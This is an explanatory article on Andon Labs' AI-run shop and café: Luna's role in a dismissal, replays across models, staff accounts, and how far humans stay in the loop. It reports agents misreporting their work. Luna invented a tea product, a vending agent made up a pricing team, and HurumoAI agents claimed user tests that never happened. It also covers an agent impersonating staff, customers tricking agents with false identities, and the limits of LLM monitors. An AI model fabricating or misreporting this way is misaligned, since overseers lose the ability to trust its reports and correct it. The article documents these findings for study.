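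Luna can watch its employees all day. According to Success, it reviewed security footage, noticed an employee looking at a phone during a slow hour, and changed the employee handbook. A human owner might be just as strict, but few would watch hours of recordings to find out what a clerk does when the shop is empty. A program can do this easily, so behaviour that a human boss would usually miss can lead to a new rule. Luna also picks up conversations. During the Axios visit, its touchscreen displayed a note that a reporter was in the store.

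Success also reported that Luna set women's pay $2 an hour below that of a man it hired. No other account seems to confirm this. The staff was small, so the gap could reflect differences in experience or duties, but California law would require Andon Labs to justify it.

In most other ways the two agents were generous. They approved all 26 requests for time off. They also let 27 unexcused late arrivals pass without a warning, according to an early count that TechFeed relayed from The Decoder. This generosity could also create legal problems. Luna once approved a schedule in which an employee worked seven days in a row, which can entitle the employee to extra pay in California. Andon Labs would be liable for that pay even if Luna didn't know the rule.

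### Seventeen late shifts

The rule that led to the dismissal came from a handbook Luna wrote six days before it hired the employee. Three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would bring a formal warning, and further lateness could bring dismissal.

The employee then arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. On one of them the employee was working alone and opened the shop 68 minutes late. At that rate, the third late arrival would have come at about the fourth shift:

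3 ÷ (17 ÷ 23) ≈ 4.1

A warning was therefore due within the first few weeks. Luna formally recorded only six of the late arrivals and ignored the other 11. Those six were still twice the number its rule required for a warning, if they fell close enough together. Andon Labs said the handbook containing the rule had "disappeared" from Luna's memory, The Star reported. The employee had also bought snacks with the company card, left the sales floor without permission and disregarded instructions.

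Accounts differ on how much Luna did about this. The Next Web described months of progressive warnings and extra training, and Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* gave a similar account. Those reports are hard to reconcile with the early count, in which neither agent had warned anyone. Most likely, the warnings came after that count, and Luna gave them without connecting them to its own policy.

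Andon Labs eventually stepped in and asked Luna to search its memory for the handbook. The Next Web reports that the company also asked whether the employee was still a good fit. TechFeed instead reports that the company told Luna to look for the grounds for dismissal, which would have been a much stronger hint.

Luna found the rule but did not at first suggest dismissal. It proposed a warning, which TechFeed describes as verbal and Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* describes as formal. An Andon Labs staff member then pointed out that the employee had already had several formal conversations and a written warning. Luna reviewed the whole history, listed the lateness, the misuse of the card, the disregarded instructions and general unreliability, and recommended that the company part ways with the employee. It offered one alternative, a final written warning followed by a two-week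 improvement plan.

Humans at Andon Labs reviewed and accepted the recommendation. Luna advised giving the news in a conversation, so a human delivered it (Pirate Wires, 2026). On 14 August the company announced what it believed to be the first case of an AI boss firing a human. It acknowledged that "we had to remind her to act".

The lab influenced the result twice, each time pushing Luna towards a harsher response. However, the second intervention corrected a factual error, and a manager who had remembered the written warning would probably not have proposed another one. The case is good evidence that Luna will recommend dismissal once someone shows it the rule and the record, and that it could not manage attendance without help. Petersson said a human boss would probably have fired the employee much sooner.

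The long delay was unkind in some ways. With a warning after the third late arrival, the employee would have known that the job was at risk while there was still time to change. Colleagues who came in on time also had to put up with the lateness for longer.

Reports disagree about which model Luna was using. The Next Web named Claude Sonnet 4.6, but that was the model at the shop's launch. TechFeed named Claude Opus 4.8, which came out in May and is almost certainly right for the August decision. Andon Labs changes the shop's model from time to time, and the tablet KQED photographed in December showed "Claude Fable 5.2". Some of the late shifts may have happened under Sonnet, so Opus may not account for all of the forgetting.

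### Would other models have made the same decision?

Andon Labs ran the same case three times on each of seven models. Four recommended dismissal every time, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra never did. Andon Labs did not explain Terra's result, but reported that more capable models chose dismissal more consistently.

Three runs are very few. A model that recommends dismissal 70% of the time would still do so in all three runs about a third of the time:

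0.7³ ≈ 0.34

Some of the differences between the models could therefore be due to chance. The broad result is more reliable, because 12 of the 21 runs came from models that made the same recommendation every time, and the recommendation was clearly not specific to Claude Opus 4.8.

After someone on the social network X predicted that the older GPT-4o would not fire anyone, Andon Labs tested it too, and it chose dismissal in 20% of runs. OpenAI's critics had long complained that GPT-4o agreed too readily with its users. That tendency might well make a model less likely to dismiss someone, but only if it extended beyond users, since the employee in this test was someone the model only read about.

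The replays started from a file in which someone had already raised the question, so they compared how the models judged the case but could not show whether any of them would have noticed 17 late arrivals without a reminder. To test that, researchers would have to give each model several weeks of ordinary shop messages, with the late arrivals scattered among deliveries and customers' questions, and check whether it opened the handbook.

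When looking for a replacement, Luna wanted to hire an applicant who raised several concerns, and the models made the same choice in all 21 replays. They treated a long series of short jobs as broad experience. When Andon Labs reminded them of the trouble with the previous employee, they decided to check references before hiring in 18 of the 21 runs.

Luna could not reach any of the applicant's referees, but it still gave the applicant a paid trial shift and again recommended hiring. The recommendation was the same in 17 of the 21 replays. Andon Labs then required one successful reference check, which Luna could not complete, so the applicant did not get the job.

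Oddly, most of the models seemed to treat checking references as important until the check failed. They may have seen it as a step to attempt rather than a source of information. A trial shift does provide some information, but a person who is late for most shifts can easily be on time for one. The condition worked because it prevented Luna from deciding that a failed check was good enough. Similarly, Claudius did better when its procedures required it to look up a price before quoting one.

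### The view from behind the counter

A few days after the announcement, one of Luna's employees told Pirate Wires, "It's the easiest job I've ever had." He had worked at the shop part-time since it opened and called Luna "a damn near non-entity". The dismissal had not unsettled him, because he had found his former colleague unreliable and strange to work with. He was more worried that Luna was failing to run the shop at a profit.

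Felix, another clerk, told *IEEE Spectrum*, in comments quoted by Slashdot, that he felt almost as if he ran the shop himself, alongside "an AI that has a checklist". Luna tracks deliveries and writes to suppliers, while the humans do the physical work. Felix sometimes ignores Luna's requests to check something in the back room because he would have to leave the sales floor unattended. Luna has also repeatedly mistaken an electrical cover in photographs of the floor for a loose coaster and asked him to remove it. He still called it a "decent manager" because it is flexible when employees need time off.

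Felix's judgement about the back room was better than Luna's, and the shop benefited when he ignored Luna's. But when staff choose which instructions to follow, their manager has little real authority over their work, despite having formal authority.

In Stockholm, the barista Kajetan Grzelczak built a "wall of shame" for Mona's purchases, a shelf in view of customers that holds items including 10 litres of oil and 9 litres of coconut milk. He told the news agency AFP that ordering "isn't really her strong suit", according to a report carried by Nova News (*Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?*). One worker at the café thought AI threatened middle managers and people in leadership positions more than workers, according to Qahwa World. That is reasonable for now, because Mona can do managerial tasks such as scheduling but not physical work such as steaming milk.

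The employees and Andon Labs told Inc. that the AI bosses were "kind, but sometimes dumb", according to The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?* These opinions come from people who still have their jobs and whose pay does not depend on the shop's sales. The dismissed employee, who could say whether the warnings were clear and whether Luna allowed any argument about them, does not seem to have given a public account.

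### HurumoAI's human employee

In 2025 the journalist Evan Ratliff founded HurumoAI, a software start-up that he staffed almost entirely with AI agents. One agent was its chief executive, and others ran technology and marketing. Luna and Mona need humans to fill the shelves and make the coffee. HurumoAI, which was developing a web app, had no such need but hired a human as well.

Ratliff wrote in the magazine *Wired* that his agents did nothing unless prompted. Once prompted, they could be hard to stop. When he joked about a company retreat, they exchanged more than 150 messages planning it and used up the credit that paid for their work. They also reported progress they had not made, such as user tests that never took place.

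Fabrications of this kind are easier to catch in a shop. If Mona reports that the bread has arrived, a barista can check the counter, and at Andon Market, Felix can see for himself that there are no customers. In a company where the agents both do the work and report on it, a false claim may survive until a human checks the product. A new human employee there would also depend on the agents for nearly all information about the company.

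### What Luna and Mona could decide

| Question | Luna | Mona |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect without approval? | Prices, many purchases, schedules and time off; not the dismissal | Many purchases and time off |
| What can it commit? | A $100,000 budget and employees' hours | A budget of about $21,000 and employees' hours |
| Who sets the goal? | Andon Labs through instructions; Anthropic through training | Andon Labs through instructions; Google through training |
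| Who can overrule or remove it? | Andon Labs; staff can ignore its instructions | Andon Labs; staff can refuse impractical requests |
| Who is answerable? | Andon Labs, as tenant and employer | Andon Labs, as employer |
| What record is there? | Sales on screens in the shop, Andon Labs' posts and reporters' visits | A screen with revenue and balance, Andon Labs' posts and reporters' visits |

Luna has had much more delegated authority over goods than Claudius had in its first month. Luna could use a card to spend thousands of dollars on stock, while Claudius depended on Andon Labs' staff to carry out its orders. Luna's authority over people is uneven. An employee who asks for a day off can rely on Luna's answer, since there is no sign that Andon Labs reviewed any of the 26 approvals, but the one decision that led to somebody losing their job went to humans first.

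## How independent were the AI managers, and how far can the reports be trusted?

According to Lichtenberg, Petersson told a business conference in June 2026 that AI agents were running real businesses without a single human decision-maker. Sarah Walker, Slack's chief operating officer, said from the audience that humans were "in the loop in the decisions". Petersson reportedly replied that AI does best in simple businesses, which did not settle whether humans were involved in the decisions. Two months later, Luna decided to dismiss an employee, but only after Petersson's staff had prompted it to review the employee's record.

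Whether an AI manager is a figurehead depends on what its helpers do. Needing help is not enough to make it one, because human executives also depend on other people's work.

### Four kinds of human help

| Kind of help | Example | Does it reduce the AI's authority? |
|---|---|---|
| Physical labour | A clerk puts a delivery on the shelves | No, if the AI decides what goes there |
| Legal acts | Andon Labs signs the lease | Only if the signer can refuse or choose the terms |
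| Approval before an action | A human approves each of Claudius's purchases | Yes |
| Rescue after a mistake | A human points out a wasteful standing order | Not when the AI acts, but it improves the results |

Human help with physical labour weakens a claim of independence the least. According to Blooloop's *Andon Market*, Luna found painters on the review site Yelp, instructed them by phone and paid them after the job. A human shop owner would do much the same. But if Luna asked a clerk to make the front table look inviting, the clerk would choose what customers saw first.

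Needing a human to perform legal acts limits an AI manager's independence less than it seems to, because every company needs a human to sign for it. The lease did limit Luna's authority, because Andon Labs took the premises before handing over to Luna. Humans had already settled the rent, which is the largest published running cost, and the address, so Luna would not be to blame for a bad location.

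Approval is harder to assess because Luna seems to have had some choice about when to ask. In Sherwood News' *We interviewed the CEO of Andon Market*, Luna said it needed sign-off from the "board", which consists of Andon Labs' staff, to change the opening hours, spend large sums or change policy. Luna lacks the power to place a large order if the payment software blocks it until one of them agrees, but not if Luna merely prefers to ask. Luna recalled that Leah Stamm, who handles approvals at Andon Labs, had once told it to do the analysis and decide for itself instead of deferring everything. Some of its requests were therefore probably voluntary, and Stamm's intervention gave the AI more responsibility.

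Stamm also rescued Luna from a small mistake. It kept reordering bottled water without considering whether the shop needed any, and cancelled the order after Stamm questioned it. Rescues like this leave the AI's authority intact, since its decision had already taken effect, but they make it look more competent than it is. Suppose a manager makes 100 decisions a month, of which 95 earn $20 each and five lose $300 each:

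95 × $20 − 5 × $300 = $400

If humans reverse four of the five bad decisions in time, the profit becomes:

95 × $20 − 1 × $300 = $1,600

The humans changed only 4% of the decisions, but those changes quadrupled the profit. A claim that an AI manager made nearly every decision alone could therefore be true even if most of its success came from human intervention.

### Luna's word for it

In April, Andon Labs published a post in Luna's name replying to sceptics on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. One had asked for logs that separated human decisions from the AI's, but the post gave examples instead. According to the post, Luna had that week ordered tinned seafood and greeting cards, arranged consignment deals and changed the staff schedule, all without human approval. When a checkout tool broke, it had asked the Board for help. The post also said that there was no "team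 of engineers pulling levers behind a curtain" and that most of Luna's dozens of daily decisions happened without human input.

The account is plausible, and its examples are specific enough for Andon Labs to confirm from its records. But it is weak evidence on its own, because Luna's statements about the shop are unreliable. According to Moneywise, Luna explained to NBC why it stocked a certain brand of tea, then emailed minutes later to admit that the shop sold no tea and that it struggled with "fabricating plausible-sounding details under conversational pressure". A few weeks after the opening, Luna told Sherwood News that tea and chocolate earned margins of 30% to 40%. The shop may have started selling tea by then, but a spring version of Andon Market's home page listed coffee, honey and olive oil and no tea.

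Agents can overstate or understate human involvement. In its August 2025 report, Andon Labs described a vending agent that told Petersson a pricing team reviewed every price change. When he asked for names, it invented four people. Another agent claimed to use a nonexistent script that filled an Amazon shopping cart and left a human to press the final button. Those agents ran on OpenAI models, while Luna runs on Claude, so the problem is not limited to one company's models.

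Luna's post also argued that the real question was whether Luna "owned the outcomes". In practice Luna doesn't, because Andon Labs pays the rent and wages and bears the losses. In an interview with Sherwood News, Luna first said it owned the shop and later said the shop belonged entirely to Andon Labs. It also said that a staff union would bargain with Luna. Andon Labs is the staff's legal employer, so the company would have to bargain with the union, though it could let Luna speak on its behalf.

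### Are the experiments marketing?

Barmann (2026) wrote in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* that the shop had "no clear purpose for existing beyond as a marketing tool" for Andon Labs. He admitted that his own article was helping with that marketing, and it seemed to him that humans had led Luna to the dismissal.

Both companies behind Project Vend have something to sell. Anthropic sells the model that ran the shop. Andon Labs' main customers are AI companies that want to know how well their models work unsupervised, according to *Andon Labs*, a profile in a directory for AI engineers. In *AI Safety as a YC Startup*, Petersson argued that people will pay to have AI safety problems solved and that the market is small but should grow.

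Andon Labs may soon have outside customers for Pion, the platform behind its own AI businesses. The company has opened a waiting list, according to technews (2026) in *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由*. Pion gives an agent email, a telephone, banking and a web browser, so that outsiders can hand it a business to run. In the spring, Andon Labs said that the shop was "not for economic opportunity". Releasing Pion does not strictly contradict that statement, because Pion is a research preview rather than a chain of shops, but the shop now also serves as a demonstration of the company's product.

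Andon Labs benefits from impressive results, which make Pion more attractive, and from alarming ones, which make safety testing seem more necessary. Dull results do neither, so the excerpts it publishes are probably more dramatic than an ordinary week in the shop.

Novelty also affects the sales figures. Andon Market's home page called it San Francisco's first AI-owned shop, listed its press coverage and offered art prints "from your AI store owner". Il Sole 24 Ore reported that Luna did not volunteer to suppliers that it was an AI, but did announce it in a press release to local media. Some early customers were paying partly for the novelty of an AI-run shop, which a human manager selling the same candles could not have offered. The fall in the café's sales after the spring suggests that this kind of demand fades quickly.

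The companies' best reply is that they published their failures. Dictador has never reported a bad decision by Mika, while Anthropic disclosed the tungsten cubes and the blue blazer. These disclosures are good evidence that the experiments were real, but weaker evidence that the published accounts are complete, because a comic failure in a snack shop does Anthropic little harm. It may even make Claude more likeable and leave readers thinking that a slightly better model could do the job.

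Andon Labs' findings about lying and price-fixing are harder to dismiss as publicity for Anthropic, its partner in Project Vend, because they made several new Claude models look worse than OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

The newspaper test is another good answer to doubts about the reports, since Anthropic could not choose which of the journalists' tricks Joanna Stern would describe. But Andon Labs supplied the software and handled the purchases, so the reporting was more independent than the experiment. Outsiders have examined the San Francisco shop more thoroughly because anyone can walk in. The visitors who received broken mugs and the reporter who found no other customers had nothing to gain from making Luna look clever or dangerous.

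### What would remain uncertain if every report were honest

Andon Labs has only one gift shop and one café, so it can't easily separate the manager's effect from the effects of location, rent and local tastes. A good human manager might also fail in Cow Hollow. There are more vending machines, but the companies kept changing the machines' models, tools and instructions, and the gift shop has changed its model too. A year's total therefore can't show how well any one version did.

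No human has run a matching business for comparison. Petersson may well be right that humans could not do much better than the AI with an office vending machine, but this is an estimate. The companies have also published few full accounts. Outsiders know the shop's balance only on certain days, mostly because reporters read it from a screen.

Much of the help was free to the AI manager. Luna could ask Andon Labs' engineers to fix a broken checkout, while an ordinary shopkeeper would have to pay someone. If Luna needed five hours of such help a week at $100 an hour, the bill for four weeks would be:

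5 × $100 × 4 = $2,000

That is about equal to the shop's total sales when its founders first gave figures in April. The true number of hours could be much lower or higher. If a business reports a profit but leaves out this cost, it could actually be losing money.

The evidence about what went wrong still holds, because one case is enough to show that an agent can accept forged board minutes as real or forget its own handbook. We can't tell from one case how often that happens or whether an AI can run a shop without help.

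### Will people be able to stay in the loop?

Andon Labs is testing AI managers because it expects human supervision to become impossible. In *Andon Labs*, its profile on the site of the start-up investor Y Combinator, the company writes that "Safety from humans in the loop is a mirage". Blooloop reported that when the shop opened, the company warned that humans "will not be able to stay in the loop" in the longer run.

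One reason is efficiency, since the founders expect models to become so good that stopping for human oversight is impractical, according to The Cognitive Revolution's notes on its interview with them. Another is competition. Petersson told Lichtenberg's audience that the danger for established companies would come from rivals with basically no humans in them. If one shop waits overnight for a person to approve a price and its competitor changes prices within seconds, the first will lose business whenever speed matters.

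The agents also produce too much text for people to monitor alone. In August 2025, when it had seven machines, Andon Labs could still read almost every conversation with a customer, but could not keep up with the agents' reasoning, tool requests and messages to one another. It therefore used other language models to monitor the agents. These models read short, overlapping stretches of text and reported anything clearly harmful as it happened. Because they saw little context, they often could not check whether an agent was telling the truth, so Andon Labs also had a reasoning model search longer stretches afterwards.

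Some invented figures show how far this argument goes. If an agent takes 2,000 steps a day and a person needs 30 seconds to check each one, supervision takes about 17 hours a day:

2,000 × 30 seconds = 60,000 seconds ≈ 17 hours

Two full-time supervisors for one small shop would cost more than a human manager. But most steps are searches and notes. If only 20 involve a large payment, a contract or somebody's job, and each takes three minutes to review, the supervisor needs one hour. So the company has a strong argument against reviewing every step, but a much weaker one against requiring approval for a few important actions.

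Andon Labs' own experience supports keeping those approvals. When customers posed as one of its employees to get cheap MacBooks, the only remaining protection was the human who had to place the order. The company then planned to keep a human in charge of high-stakes actions until it was certain that the models and its controls could withstand such tricks. It can rely on people now and expect not to have them later without contradicting itself, but businesses that needed people to rescue them are poor evidence that AI can operate safely without humans.

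This objection is now weaker for vending machines, which newer models seem to run well with less help. It still applies to the shop and the café, where humans had to stop Mona from impersonating staff and remind Luna of its own rules. In June 2026, while both businesses were losing money, Petersson estimated that an AI could be running something like Walmart in about two years and health care in about five. That estimate is not absurd given how fast progress has been, but every business Andon Labs has run is far simpler than Walmart.

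"Will not be able to" may also be too strong for what is partly a choice about cost. A law requiring a human to decide every dismissal would bind all competitors equally, so no firm would gain by skipping that step. Andon Labs thinks the change is coming regardless and would rather go first and monitor it closely. Pion could bring the change sooner by letting many more people start such businesses. According to technews, the company acknowledges that large numbers of unattended AI businesses could cause more accidents, and says powerful automatic monitoring has to come first. The Japanese writer found its plans for that monitoring still rather abstract.

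### What a stronger experiment would publish

The accounts should cover all costs, including rent, wages, the model's running costs and Andon Labs' staff time at a realistic hourly rate, and show who paid each one. If they also gave monthly figures and the date of every change of model or instructions, readers could at least see whether profits changed at the same times.

A public log of human interventions would answer the question that Luna's post left open. Each entry should give the time, the kind of help, whether the AI asked for it, and how much money was at stake. The log should also include requests that the humans simply approved, so that readers can calculate how often they refused. Andon Labs says it already monitors every interaction at the shop, so it probably has most of this information, but it would have to remove private details about staff and customers before publishing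 it.

The comparison shop should have a human manager, the same budget and a similar rent, and neither shop should advertise who runs it. With only one pair of shops, much of the result would still depend on chance. The managers could swap shops after six months, so that any advantage in location would help each of them for half the year.

A cheaper test would have an experienced shopkeeper shadow the AI, the reverse of Petersson's advice that large companies let an AI run a shadow copy of the business and see where it fails. Each morning, Andon Labs could give the shopkeeper the same messages and sales figures as Luna and ask for a written list of decisions before revealing Luna's. Nobody would carry out the shopkeeper's decisions, so the test could not measure their effect on profit, but it would have shown on which late shift a competent human would have given the first warning.
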